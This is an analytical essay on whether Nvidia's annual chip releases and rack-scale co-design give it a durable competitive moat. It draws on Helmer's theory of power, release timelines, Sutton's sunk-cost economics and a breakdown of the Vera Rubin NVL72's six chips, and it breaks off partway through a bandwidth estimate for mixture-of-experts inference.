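# Whether annual releases and system-level co-design give a vendor a durable moat in AI accelerators

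## What a durable advantage in AI chips would mean

An AI accelerator is a chip that does the arithmetic of AI models far faster than an ordinary processor can. A model is a very large collection of numbers, and using it means multiplying those numbers, table by table, with other numbers that represent a user's text or image. Most of these multiplications don't depend on one another, so a chip with thousands of arithmetic units can do them side by side. The numbers also have to reach those units in time, so designers place stacks of very fast memory next to the processor. The best-known accelerators are Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), originally made for video games. Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are more specialized, giving up some of the GPU's flexibility to do more multiplication on the same area of silicon.

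Accelerators are used for training and inference. In training, developers run huge amounts of data through a model, measure how far its output is from the right answer, adjust the model's parameters slightly and repeat. Training a leading model takes many thousands of chips for weeks or months, and the links between the chips matter about as much as the chips themselves. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. Each answer takes little computing compared with training, but the operator pays for every request, so cost per answer and speed matter most. Memory often limits inference before arithmetic does. Martin (2026) reported in *The 10 Hottest AI Chips Of 2026* that Google's eighth generation of TPUs is the first to come in different versions for large-scale training and real-time reasoning. Nvidia does not publish separate sales figures for training and inference.

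### Who designs, makes and buys the chips

Nvidia designs its accelerators and leaves most of the making to others. It sends a design file to TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer. TSMC makes the processors and packages them with memory from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron, and assembly firms in Taiwan then build the racks. Dwarkesh Patel, in *Jensen Huang*, an April 2026 podcast interview with Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive, laid out this chain and asked whether a company that in effect writes software for others to manufacture could become a commodity business itself. Huang's answers are the fullest recent statement of the case for Nvidia's staying power. (He resigned in November, as Wheatley (2026) reported in *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*; by 1 December the trade press was writing about his return.)

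Nvidia and its rivals depend on the same few suppliers. TSMC does about 90 per cent of advanced packaging, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits, according to Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*. Manufacturing skill therefore does little to set Nvidia apart, though priority access to the suppliers' capacity might.

Nvidia is a merchant vendor, meaning it sells its chips to anyone. So are AMD, its closest merchant competitor, and smaller firms such as Cerebras. A custom chip is an accelerator that a large buyer designs, often with a partner such as Broadcom, at first for its own data centres. Google's TPU, Amazon's Trainium and Microsoft's Maia all began this way. Nvidia's customers pay a price that includes Nvidia's profit, whereas Google pays its suppliers and keeps whatever a merchant would have earned on top. The distinction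 between merchant and custom chips is becoming less clear, since Google began selling TPUs to outside customers such as the AI developer Anthropic in 2026.

Buyers are few and large, and the biggest are the hyperscalers, the handful of companies that run the largest cloud data centres. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. All except Oracle also develop their own accelerators. Google owned the most capacity, which Epoch AI attributes to Google's TPUs. Specialist cloud firms that rent out accelerators, such as CoreWeave, are the next largest buyers, followed by AI developers, ordinary companies and governments.

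### Nvidia's position in late 2026

In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion, 103 per cent more than a year earlier, and $107.6 billion of it came from data centres. Net income was $65.3 billion. Gross margin was 74.8 per cent, which means that goods Nvidia sold for $100 cost it about $25 to make. A rival that could make equally good systems at the same cost could charge much less than Nvidia and still make a gross profit.

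Nvidia's sales are growing fastest outside the hyperscalers. A digest of the company's regulatory filing, secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), splits data-centre revenue into $60.1 billion from hyperscalers and $47.5 billion from AI clouds, industry and other enterprises. The second group's spending rose 195 per cent in a year, and the growth rates imply that hyperscaler spending rose by about 70 per cent. So the customers best able to design their own chips are increasing their purchases from Nvidia more slowly than the rest, though still substantially.

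Nvidia also expects its margin to fall. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026) reprints its outlook for the next quarter, which is revenue of about $130 billion at a gross margin of 71 to 72 per cent. At the middle of that range, $100 of sales would cost Nvidia $28.50, about 13 per cent more than before. The cause matters for judging whether Nvidia's advantage is durable. Blackwood (2026), in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*, notes that Nvidia now sells whole racks, which combine processors, memory and networking parts with different cost structures, and lists memory costs among the new worries. If higher memory costs explain the fall, the money is going to memory makers, and no rival has yet forced Nvidia to lower its prices.

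Analysts use market shares to compare a vendor with its competitors, since profits alone do not show this. Revenue share is the vendor's part of the money buyers spend on accelerators, and compute share is its part of the computing capacity shipped. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* measures that capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. One seventh-generation TPU counts as about 2.3. The two shares can differ because a vendor with a high mark-up collects more money for the same capacity.

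The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) measures market concentration as the sum of firms' squared percentage shares, with a maximum of 10,000. US competition agencies call a market highly concentrated when its HHI is above 1,800. Akimitsu cites an estimate that one firm supplies about 86 per cent of AI accelerators, which would put the index at 7,396 or higher. But Akimitsu also cites industrial economists' warning that a high index does not prove market power, since a firm may have won its share by being better.

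### A benefit and a barrier

Investors use the word "moat", and people apply it to almost anything that seems to protect a company. In his book *7 Powers*, the strategy consultant and investor Hamilton Helmer offers a stricter concept, which he calls "power". He defines it as "the set of conditions creating the potential for persistent differential returns", in the extracts that Moros published under the title *7 Powers*. This means that a company with power can keep earning more than its competitors. Helmer told Gilbert and Rosenthal (2020), the hosts of the business podcast *Acquired*, that power has two necessary and sufficient conditions, a benefit and a barrier. The benefit must materially raise cash flow through higher prices, lower costs or smaller investment needs. The barrier must prevent competitors from taking the benefit away even though they know about it, want it and are capable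 people. Helmer regards his list of seven powers as a careful account of what moats are, so it is fair to define a moat as a benefit plus a barrier to copying it.

Benefits are common, and Helmer gives the example of a coffee chain that finds a better cup. A barrier is harder to get, and it has to hold against every kind of competitor, including firms that have not yet entered the market and firms that meet the same need in another way. Helmer writes that "any one arbitrageur is enough to drive down differential margins". Nvidia could have a moat against AMD but none against Google, and a customer with access to TPUs could then bargain as if Nvidia had no moat.

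A lead is a benefit without a barrier that stops competitors from matching it. Intel began as a memory-chip company, and by Helmer's account it had celebrated founders, money and probably the first product on the market. But nothing stopped others from making memory chips too, and they drove the profit out of the business. Intel later made its lasting fortune from processors.

Profit from a shortage can look even more like a moat, because margins are high and customers have no alternative. During the AI boom, for example, memory chip prices rose about sixfold in a year, according to the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. They rose because demand exceeded what the factories could produce, not because the memory makers had become much harder to imitate. New factories can end such a shortage.

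Size alone is weak evidence of a durable advantage either. Uber has vast numbers of drivers and riders, and each group makes the service better for the other. Helmer, who disclaimed expertise, guessed that this gives Uber little lasting profit, because the gain from extra size levels off and a competitor such as Lyft can grow big enough to reach that point too. Size is a barrier only where a smaller rival remains at a disadvantage that it cannot afford to close.

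Two estimates suggest that an advantage must last more than about three years to count as durable rather than as a lead or a shortage. Helmer points out that in a standard valuation of a company growing at about 10 per cent a year, some 85 per cent of the value comes after year three. Huang told Patel that no bottleneck in the chip supply chain lasts longer than two or three years.

### The argument and what would count against it

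Huang gave Patel several reasons for Nvidia's success. "Every single year you can count on us," he said of the release schedule, and he called Nvidia an "extreme co-design company". He also stressed CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform and software libraries, and the hundreds of millions of Nvidia GPUs already in use. Set out as premises, with one that Huang did not state, the argument runs:

1. Annual releases keep the vendor ahead at any date.
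2. Co-design, meaning the design of chips, networks, racks and software together so that each suits the others, yields gains that makers of single parts cannot match.
3. Leaving costs large buyers more than a rival can offer them.
4. Premises 1 to 3 would still hold if supply were plentiful.

Conclusion: high share and high margins will last.

A vendor under pressure may cut prices to keep its market share, or keep its prices and lose share, so one of the conclusion's two claims can be true while the other is false.

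Premise 1 is false if a rival sells, at the same date, a product that does some large class of work more cheaply. Even if it is true, it describes a lead that Nvidia has to win again each year. A year in which Nvidia released a product late would show whether buyers stay only for the release schedule, in which case they would leave, or also for some other reason, in which case they would wait.

The pace of annual releases might be a barrier if rivals could not afford to match it. Nvidia's operating expenses, including research, were $9.2 billion in the October quarter, about 8 per cent of revenue. A competitor with a tenth of Nvidia's revenue would have to spend roughly 80 per cent of it to match that. Helmer calls this scale economies, and it should be a large disadvantage for a small chip company. It is a much smaller one for Google, which can pay for chip design out of its other businesses.

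The weak point of premise 2 is the phrase "makers of single parts". If a buyer assembled a cluster from different firms' components and it matched an Nvidia rack on cost per unit of work, that would refute the premise. But the premise could be true without protecting any vendor, because the serious rivals do not sell single parts either. AMD has its own 72-GPU rack, and Google designs its chips alongside its own AI models. In Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, argues that the Chinese developer DeepSeek shaped its model around Nvidia's Hopper chips, and that the different model designs of OpenAI and Anthropic pull the two companies towards different hardware. If he is right, much of the gain from co-design comes from matching a particular model to a particular chip, and any vendor that works closely with a large developer can get it.

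Premise 3 concerns switching costs, which are what a buyer must spend or lose to move work from one supplier's chips to another's. Suppose a buyer spends $10 billion a year on accelerators and a rival offers the same work for 20 per cent less. The buyer would save $4 billion over two years, so it should switch if rewriting software, retraining staff and delay would cost less than that. Much of the rewriting costs about the same for ten thousand chips as for a million, so switching is cheapest per chip for the largest buyers, who matter most to Nvidia's revenue. Dwarkesh Patel put a version of this point to Huang, arguing that when Nvidia's margin is 70 per cent, a buyer's own chip can be much worse than Nvidia's and still be worth having. Huang answered that the partners who help design custom chips also take margins of about 65 per cent.

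Anthropic already does much of its computing on Google's and Amazon's chips. Huang called this "a unique instance, not a trend". It would count against premise 3 if a second and a third large developer moved most of their work off Nvidia, or if Nvidia cut prices to keep them from leaving.

Premise 4 is the hardest to check, because Nvidia's recent success has come during a shortage that Huang himself acknowledges. Helmer's account of visiting Cromemco, a personal-computer maker, in the mid-1980s is a useful caution. The company was profitable and growing at triple-digit rates, and its founder nearly threw him out for asking what would happen in a shake-out. When demand exceeds supply, an observer cannot tell from strong results which companies have a barrier.

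Scarcity could also be more directly making Nvidia's advantage look stronger than it is, because rivals cannot buy parts that Nvidia has reserved. Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's summary. Helmer calls privileged access to something others want a cornered resource, and it is a barrier for as long as it lasts. But by Huang's own estimate of two to three years per bottleneck, it would not last long enough to be a durable advantage.

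However, Huang says Nvidia never sells to the highest bidder, and SemiAnalysis found that Nvidia barely changed its prices during the boom, so some buyers who could not get its chips may have settled for a competitor's. If so, plentiful supply would raise Nvidia's share. The strongest evidence against premise 4 would be a period in which buyers could get Nvidia's systems promptly and rivals still gained share or forced its margins down.

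## Annual releases and whether they keep a vendor ahead

Nvidia releases a new data-centre product every year, and premise 1 is that these releases keep it ahead at any given time. A new product can be either a new architecture, which redesigns the chip's arithmetic units and the paths that supply them with data, or a mid-cycle upgrade, which keeps the architecture and adds memory, speed or more silicon.

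Nvidia's releases used to be unevenly spaced. It announced Volta in May 2017, Ampere three years later and Hopper 22 months after that, in March 2022. In April 2021 Huang showed a data-centre roadmap with a new architecture every two years and probably an upgrade in between. The Next Platform's *Driving Down The AI System Roadmap With Nvidia* dates the annual plan to October 2023, when Nvidia included a new roadmap in an investor presentation. By then buyers were arranging money, land, power and cooling years ahead, and they needed to know what hardware would go into their data centres.

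| Product | Kind of release | Announced | In volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100) | New architecture | March 2022 | Quarter to October 2022 |
| Hopper H200 | Mid-cycle upgrade | November 2023 | Second quarter of 2024 |
| Blackwell | New architecture | March 2024 | Quarter to January 2025 |
| Blackwell Ultra | Mid-cycle upgrade | March 2025 | Mid-2025 |
| Rubin | New architecture | Named June 2024, launched January 2026 | Quarter to October 2026 |
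| Rubin Ultra | Mid-cycle upgrade | June 2024 | Planned for 2027 |
| Feynman | New architecture | March 2025 | Planned for 2028 |

Blackwell reached buyers in volume 27 months after Hopper, and Rubin 21 months after Blackwell. If Feynman arrives in 2028, it will follow Rubin by about two years. Nvidia still releases a new architecture roughly every two years and sells an upgrade in the year between. It was already doing this with the H200, before the annual schedule took effect. The main changes in 2023 were that the upgrade, which Huang had called only likely in 2021, became a fixed part of the schedule, and that Nvidia started to plan bigger upgrades.

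Performance gains differ a good deal between releases. The Next Platform gives peak speeds in 4-bit arithmetic, a coarse number format that suits inference. Blackwell reaches 10 petaflops (10 million billion operations a second), Blackwell Ultra 15 and Rubin 50. Blackwell Ultra is therefore 1.5 times as fast as Blackwell, while Rubin, a new architecture, is 3.3 times as fast as Blackwell Ultra. Nvidia planned to reach 100 petaflops with Rubin Ultra by putting four pieces of silicon in each package, where Rubin has two. Speed per piece would stay the same, and silicon is a large part of what a chip costs to make.

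Nvidia claims much larger gains for Rubin than the chip speeds alone would suggest. At the launch, Nvidia (2026) promised inference at as little as a tenth of Blackwell's cost per token (a token is a word or a fragment of one), and credited the gain to designing six chips together. That figure is a best case, so typical savings could be much smaller. Whether joint design delivers gains of that order is the subject of premise 2.

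### How fast each generation replaced the last

Buyers moved quickly to the new chips. Nvidia reported $11 billion of Blackwell revenue for the quarter to January 2025, the first quarter of volume sales. One quarter later, Blackwell made up nearly 70 per cent of data-centre computing revenue, which excludes networking. According to Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), Hopper revenue had fallen to about $2 billion by the quarter to October 2025, less than 5 per cent of computing revenue. Blackwell Ultra had overtaken the original Blackwell by then and accounted for about two-thirds of the family's sales.

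Annual releases make it hard for a rival to catch up by matching the product Nvidia is selling now. A firm that set out in 2023 to match Hopper and succeeded by the middle of 2025 would have matched a product that Nvidia's customers had nearly stopped ordering. Premise 1 is right in the sense that a competitor has to aim at what Nvidia will be selling by the time its own product is ready, though a published roadmap at least shows what that product is planned to be.

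Revenue by generation depends on what Nvidia chooses to make as well as on what customers want. When Nvidia moves its reserved factory capacity from Hopper to Blackwell, Hopper's revenue falls even if customers still want more Hopper chips.

### Two slips

The schedule has slipped at least once. In May 2024 Huang expected Blackwell production to ramp up in the August to October quarter. That August, after press reports of a design flaw, Nvidia said it had changed the chip's mask, the template for printing its circuits, because too many chips were defective. In October Huang called the flaw "100% Nvidia's fault". Volume sales began in the November to January quarter, about three months late.

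While Blackwell was delayed, Nvidia's data-centre revenue still rose, from $26.3 billion in the quarter to July 2024 to $30.8 billion in the next, because customers bought Hopper chips, especially the upgraded H200. Something other than the newest chip was keeping them. It may have been software and habit, or the lack of another vendor with as many chips to sell. It is unclear which, because the delay lasted three months and came during a shortage.

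The other delay is disputed, and would be longer. At its March 2026 conference, Nvidia showed Kyber, a rack that joins 144 Rubin Ultra packages into one machine, compared with 72 packages in the current Oberon rack. On 6 July, SemiAnalysis posted that Kyber had moved from 2027 to 2028 because its midplane, a large circuit board at the centre of the rack, was too hard to manufacture. According to The News International's *Nvidia's next-generation AI servers reportedly delayed until 2028* (2026), Nvidia had planned to bolt two existing racks together as a stopgap, but cancelled this after cloud providers objected to the awkward layout and the work of running it.

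More important for premise 1, SemiAnalysis also claimed in these posts that Nvidia had cancelled the four-piece Rubin Ultra and kept a two-piece version with about half the real performance, according to 龙's Chinese account, *SemiAnalysis再度盘前爆料*. Half of 100 petaflops is 50, the figure for the Rubin that Nvidia already sells. If SemiAnalysis is right, the 2027 release will add little peak speed per package, whatever it adds in memory or networking, and Nvidia will have kept its annual schedule in name only.

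Nvidia disputed reports of a Kyber delay, saying that its roadmap was unchanged (Li, 2026, *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline*). A week later, Huang promised large volumes of the current product but did not address the Kyber reports (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*). Suppliers in Taiwan said that a delay to the rack was unlikely to change the chip roadmap or Nvidia's dominance (Tu, 2026, *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact*). In November, Nvidia again called the roadmap "on track". These statements are compatible with a late Kyber, since Nvidia could ship Rubin Ultra on time in the older rack, and SemiAnalysis expects it to ship large quantities that way. Whether Kyber is late will be clear in 2027.

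*Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) puts Rubin's revenue in its first volume quarter at about $20 billion, nearly double Blackwell's. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) calls this the fastest product ramp in the company's history. Nvidia had said the same of the H200 in November 2024 and of Blackwell three months later. In a market that doubles every year, a new product is almost certain to set a record in dollars. But Rubin made up 19 per cent of data-centre revenue in its first volume quarter, compared with 31 per cent for Blackwell in its own.

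This doesn't show that Rubin is in trouble. Nvidia had far more Blackwell to sell alongside it, and the quarter to January 2027 will be a fairer guide. The $20 billion is evidence that Nvidia got back on schedule after the Blackwell delay, but it has no bearing on the Kyber reports, which concern the next product.

### Why a lead does not grow by itself

If Nvidia's chips do g times as much work per dollar each year as they did the year before, they improve by a factor of gᵗ after t years. A rival that improves just as fast but runs k years behind is at gᵗ⁻ᵏ on the same scale. Nvidia's lead is the ratio of the two, gᵏ, which doesn't change with t. With g equal to 2 and a lag of one year, the rival offers half as much work per dollar as Nvidia in both 2026 and 2036.

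If a vendor and its rival both release annually, the vendor's lead stays the same size. The rival needs to shorten its lag only once to eliminate that lead.

If a rival releases every two years and improves by g² each time, where g is Nvidia's annual improvement factor, its long-run rate matches Nvidia's. The rival is level with Nvidia in each release year and behind by a factor of g the year after. Averaged over the cycle, it trails by the square root of g, or about 1.4 when g is 2, which is equivalent to a steady lag of six months. A buyer large enough to time its orders can do better than this average by ordering from the rival in its release years.

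A faster release schedule widens a vendor's lead only if it raises the vendor's rate of improvement. If Nvidia and a rival started level and improved by factors of 2.0 and 1.8 a year, the ratio of Nvidia's performance to the rival's would grow by 11 per cent a year and reach 1.7 after five years. Because small differences in rate compound, this is the version of premise 1 that would amount to a moat.

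Frequent releases might raise a vendor's rate of improvement. Engineers learn from each product in the field, and a yearly cycle gives them more products to learn from. Overlapping design teams can put a new idea into the next chip instead of waiting two years. But much of the improvement comes from suppliers that serve everybody. TSMC's finer manufacturing processes and the memory makers' faster stacks arrive on the suppliers' schedules, and AMD and Google can buy them too.

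Nvidia's record of annual releases is too short to settle whether they keep a vendor ahead. Peak 4-bit speed rose fivefold in the 21 months between Blackwell and Rubin, or about 2.5-fold a year. Hopper had no 4-bit mode, so this measure can't show how quickly speed rose under the earlier release schedule. Peak speed also leaves out price, which differs between Blackwell and Rubin packages.

A lag can cut a rival's profit without driving it out of the market. At Nvidia's present gross margin, a system that sells for $100 costs about $25 to make. A rival with the same production cost and half the performance can charge $50, match Nvidia on work per dollar of purchase price, and keep $25. At a lag worth a factor of 2.5 it charges $40 and keeps $15, and at a factor of 4 it keeps nothing. The true limit is tighter, because a slower chip also uses more electricity and floor space for each unit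 of work, and the buyer will want a discount for that. On this arithmetic, a lead of a year or so lets Nvidia charge more than its rivals but leaves them enough to stay in business, provided they can pay for the next design.

### Paying for a new design every year

The best argument that annual releases are a barrier to competitors is the fixed cost of chip design. Designing a chip costs about the same whether the firm sells ten thousand or ten million. If the cost is also the same whether the firm sells the chip for one year or two, releasing a new design every year instead of every two years doubles design spending.

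*Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), by the economist John Sutton, explains how sunk costs shape an industry. Some are exogenous, meaning that technology sets them, as when every entrant must build a plant of a certain size. As the market grows, it has room for more such plants, and the leading firms' shares can fall toward zero. Other sunk costs are endogenous, meaning that firms choose how much to spend, for example on advertising or research to make buyers prefer their product. A larger market increases the reward for being preferred, so the leading firms spend more. Competing with them then costs more, and a large market need not hold more firms than a small one.

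Sutton tested this on twenty food and drink industries in six countries. Larger markets tended to be more fragmented where firms advertised little, but where they advertised heavily, the biggest firms held substantial shares even in the largest markets. He later extended the theory to research spending.

Accelerators fit the endogenous case fairly well. Nvidia spent $7.1 billion on research and development in the quarter to July 2026, 64 per cent more than a year earlier (Nvidia, 2026). A firm with a tenth of Nvidia's revenue would have to spend 79 per cent of its own revenue to match Nvidia's total operating expenses of $9.2 billion in the October quarter, a larger share than Nvidia's gross margin.

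The trend in Nvidia's spending relative to its sales is less favourable to the company than the level. In the quarter to July 2025 its operating expenses were 11.6 per cent of revenue, so a firm a tenth its size would have needed 116 per cent of its own revenue to match them. Nvidia's spending is escalating, as Sutton's theory predicts, but its sales are growing faster, so the market share a challenger needs has been shrinking. A rival with a gross margin of 50 per cent could cover $9.2 billion a quarter with $18.4 billion of sales, about 16 per cent of what Nvidia sells. That would be hard for a start-up to reach, but a market this large would have room for several firms of that size if they could keep 50 per cent margins while competing with one another.

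A challenger doesn't have to match the whole sum either. Nvidia's expenses also pay for work on games, cars and humanoid robots, which a firm that sells only accelerators doesn't need. Such a firm could also release a new chip every other year, saving perhaps half the design cost and accepting the average handicap of √g.

In Sutton's argument, escalation keeps an industry concentrated only when one line of research improves the product for most buyers at once. If groups of buyers want different things, a small firm can spend heavily on one group's needs and make the best product for that group. Inference may be splitting from training in this way. Nvidia now sells a separate inference chip, the Groq 3, alongside its GPUs, which suggests that no single design is best at everything.

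Annual releases are a partial moat at most, because Google and the other hyperscalers can also fund chip design from their main businesses. How much the releases protect Nvidia depends on the competitor.

### Competing with chips already sold

An accelerator keeps working for years after purchase, so Nvidia's newest chip competes with rivals' chips and with the older Nvidia chips still in service. Even a vendor with no rivals would have to keep improving its product to give customers a reason to buy again.

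Ronald Goettler and Brett Gordon measured this effect in *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?* (2011), a study of PC processors. In their model, Intel and AMD each set a price and decide how much to invest every quarter, and more investment makes a quality improvement more likely. A firm that is behind gets more from each dollar because it can learn from the leader. Consumers already own a processor and decide whether to keep it or buy a new one, taking into account that processors will soon be better and cheaper.

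Goettler and Gordon fitted the model to quarterly data from 1993 to 2004 and then ran it again without AMD. In that second run, Intel's chips improved 4.2 per cent faster, but consumers were about $12 billion a year worse off because a monopolist charges more.

Competition from AMD gives Intel a reason to innovate, since a better chip wins customers from its rival. But it also holds prices down, so each improvement earns less. The first effect is weaker than one might think, because chips are durable goods and Intel has to outdo its own earlier ones with or without AMD. Goettler and Gordon estimate that the effect on prices was slightly stronger.

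The pace of Nvidia's annual releases can't by itself show whether rivals face a barrier. People read it either as proof that competition is pressing Nvidia or as proof that rivals can't keep up. But a seller of durable goods with no competition might release products at much the same pace, because new products are how it sells to customers who already own its older ones.

The study applies only partly to Nvidia. Households replacing a computer are numerous and have no influence on the price, whereas Nvidia's largest customers are few, bargain hard and can design chips themselves. Nvidia's buyers are also mostly adding machines rather than replacing them. On the November 2025 call, Colette Kress, its chief financial officer, said that every generation in service back to Ampere was fully utilized. While that lasts, old chips take few sales from new ones, but they will compete with new ones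 when the expansion slows.

New chips compete with the chips customers already own. Suppose, using figures invented for illustration, that a new chip costs $3 an hour to own and $1 an hour to run, while an old chip that is already paid for costs only $1 an hour to run. Replacing the old chip saves money only if the new one does more than four times as much work. That takes two years if performance doubles each year, and about three and a half if it grows by a factor of 1.5 a year. Annual releases therefore don't produce annual replacement, and in a market without growth each year's chip would sell mainly to owners whose chips were old enough to be worth replacing.

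### Whether buyers can keep up

The practice carries costs for the buyer, and critics of the annual schedule think these will eventually slow it down.

The oldest worry about annual releases is that buyers will wait for the next chip. Nvidia launched Rubin in January 2026, promising a tenfold fall in cost, at least six months before anyone could buy it in quantity. If waiting were a serious problem, sales of Blackwell should have fallen, but Nvidia's revenue rose 18 per cent between the April and July quarters, to $96.2 billion. A buyer who waits during a shortage loses its place in the queue and the income those chips would have earned. The rise in revenue is good evidence that announcing early does no harm while demand exceeds supply, but weak evidence about any other time.

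Older chips also lose value each time a better one arrives, and the dispute over this is as much about accounting as engineering. Companies spread the cost of servers over their expected useful life, so the annual charge for $10 billion of accelerators is about $1.7 billion over six years or $3.3 billion over three. In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry argued that the hyperscalers assume lives that are too long and would therefore understate depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. At the start of 2025 Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened its own to five and a half.

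Nvidia has argued both that new chips make old ones obsolete and that old ones stay useful. In March 2025 Huang joked that once Blackwell was shipping in volume "you couldn't give Hoppers away". Eight months later Kress told investors that A100 chips from six years before were still running at full utilization, and presented long life as an advantage over other firms' accelerators. (The A100 came out in May 2020, so five and a half years is closer.) Both statements could be true, because a chip can run at full utilization and still earn a small fraction of what it earned when new. Kress's claim also leaves out the A100s that owners have switched off.

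When Nvidia releases a faster chip, every older accelerator loses value, including AMD's, so buyers can't avoid depreciation by switching suppliers. But they can respond by paying less for each chip, because they expect it to earn money for a shorter time. This puts pressure on Nvidia's prices rather than its market share.

The strongest objection to annual releases is that operators cannot refit a data centre every twelve months. Data centres take years to plan, and their power and cooling have to suit the racks inside. Nvidia has responded by keeping Blackwell's 72-package rack format for Rubin, and Kress stressed on the 2025 call that Rubin would remain compatible with the earlier systems. According to Kerravala, hyperscalers brought Rubin into production in about a month, half the time Blackwell had taken.

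Kyber's delay suggests a limit to annual releases. According to SemiAnalysis, the new Kyber rack is late, but the chip is not. Customers also refused the stopgap because it would have demanded too much of their staff. Nvidia can evidently release new chips every year in a familiar rack, but new racks seem to take longer. It planned to get most of its 2027 gain from a new rack with 144 packages instead of 72.

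A predictable release schedule helps buyers plan. The Next Platform observes that customers invest in roadmaps, not just single products. An operator that starts building a data center in 2026 for machines it will install in 2028 wants to know that there will be a product and roughly how much power it will draw. Nvidia's record of shipping within a quarter or so of the promised date is worth money to such a buyer, even in a year when a competitor has a better chip. This reputation takes years to build, so it is harder to copy than any one chip, but a year's delay to Kyber would damage it.

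### Whether the roadmap depends on one person

Huang has led Nvidia since 1993 and presented nearly every chip discussed here. On 12 November 2026 Nvidia announced that he had resigned, made Kress interim chief executive and said it expected the product roadmap to continue without interruption. Wheatley reported that five days later Kress raised the growth forecast for the fiscal year ending in January 2028 from 70 to 75 per cent. News that the board had unanimously reinstated Huang came eleven days after the resignation (Hunt, 2026, *NVIDIA's board unanimously reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO and president*).

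Kerravala, writing while Huang was still out, thought that Nvidia had shown it could execute without its founder but had yet to show who would decide its direction. The first judgment is generous, because the products due before 2028 were already in design or production when Huang left. Nvidia named Rubin in June 2024 and shipped it in volume more than two years later, and Feynman has been on the roadmap since March 2025. Kress also said that supply agreements ran to the end of the decade. Huang's eleven-day absence could have caused a panic among customers or suppliers, but it didn't. Only the products after Feynman would begin to show whether Nvidia would choose its architectures as well under someone else.

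## Designing chips, networks and software as one system

Premise 2 is that makers of single parts can't match the gains from co-design. To judge it, we need to know how Rubin's six chips work together and how much of the gain disappears when the same GPUs run in ordinary servers.

### Inside a rack-scale system

A rack-scale system is a cabinet of accelerators that works as one machine and is sold as a unit. Before Blackwell, the usual unit was a server with eight GPUs. Nvidia's NVL72 racks connect 72 GPUs through a copper backplane. The very fast links inside such a machine are called the scale-up network, and the slower links between machines are called the scale-out network.

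The Vera Rubin NVL72 holds 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs, the general-purpose processors that feed the GPUs data. In its technical description, Nvidia explains which bottleneck each of the six types of chip is meant to remove. The speeds it lists are specifications, but the performance multiples are Nvidia's own claims.

A GPU answering requests spends much of its time waiting for model data to arrive from memory. The Rubin GPU reads its memory at 22 terabytes a second, nearly three times as fast as Blackwell. It reaches 50 petaflops of 4-bit arithmetic only with hardware that compresses data as it passes through, and it reaches 35 petaflops on dense arithmetic.

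The Vera CPU prepares data, schedules work and runs the tools that an AI agent calls. If it falls behind, the GPUs sit idle. It has up to 1.5 terabytes of memory, three times as much as its predecessor. GPUs can use this memory for data that doesn't fit in their own, such as the KV cache, the model's working record of a conversation so far.

The NVLink 6 switch connects every GPU in the rack to every other at 3.6 terabytes a second, double the previous speed. When all the GPUs need the sum of their partial results, the switch also does the addition itself, which Nvidia says can halve the traffic for that operation.

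The other three chips handle what is outside the rack. The ConnectX-9 network card sends data out at 1.6 terabits a second per GPU. It paces the traffic because GPUs that finish a step together can jam the network by all transmitting at once. The BlueField-4 data-processing unit takes over storage, security and network tasks from the CPU. It also manages a pool of flash storage for KV caches, which otherwise fill the GPUs' memory or have to be computed again. Nvidia claims up to five times as many tokens a second as with conventional storage. The Spectrum-6 Ethernet switch joins racks together. It converts electrical signals to optical ones in the same package as the switch chip, which Nvidia says makes the network about five times as power-efficient.

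The table gives the speed at which one GPU can exchange data, in gigabytes a second. The figures for links count one direction only.

| Partner | Blackwell generation | Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Its own memory | 8,000 | 22,000 |
| Other GPUs in the rack | 900 | 1,800 |
| The CPU | 450 | 900 |
| Other racks | 100 | 200 |

Links inside the rack are nine times as fast as those leaving it. Link speed doubled, while the chips' dense 4-bit arithmetic speed rose 3.5-fold. A faster GPU on the old links would have spent more of its time waiting for data, so there was a sound engineering reason to redesign everything together.

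SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia resets the economics of AI factories, again* (2026), an analysis favourable to the company, calls the gains from co-design multiplicative, with parts about five times better and the whole system about ten times better. But if the same program runs in the same way and each stage speeds up by at most five times, the whole job can't speed up by more than that. A tenfold gain must have another source, such as a new way of dividing the model among the GPUs or a comparison at a response speed that the older machine can barely reach.

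### Why link speed can matter more than chip speed

A mixture-of-experts model divides most of its layers into many small networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that hardware firms often use for tests, has 671 billion parameters. Most of its layers have 256 experts, and each token uses eight of them per layer. Stored as 8-bit numbers, the model needs about 670 gigabytes, more than one GPU can hold, so operators spread the experts over several.

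When a system serves many users at once, nearly every expert has work at every step, so each GPU has to read its whole share of the model from memory. Spreading the model across 32 Blackwell GPUs instead of eight cuts each GPU's share from 84 gigabytes to 21, and the time to read it from about 10.5 milliseconds to 2.6.

Spreading the experts out increases traffic between GPUs, though. In each of 58 layers, a token's data, a list of 7,168 numbers, must go to the GPUs that hold its eight experts, and the results must come back. At two bytes per number, that is about 13 megabytes for every token the model produces. If each GPU handles 100 users' tokens at a time, it sends about 1.3 gigabytes at every step. The following estimates leave out the time spent on arithmetic and assume that reading and sending don't overlap.

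| Layout | Reading the model | Exchanging data | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 GPUs in one server | 10.5 ms | 1.3 ms | 11.8 ms |
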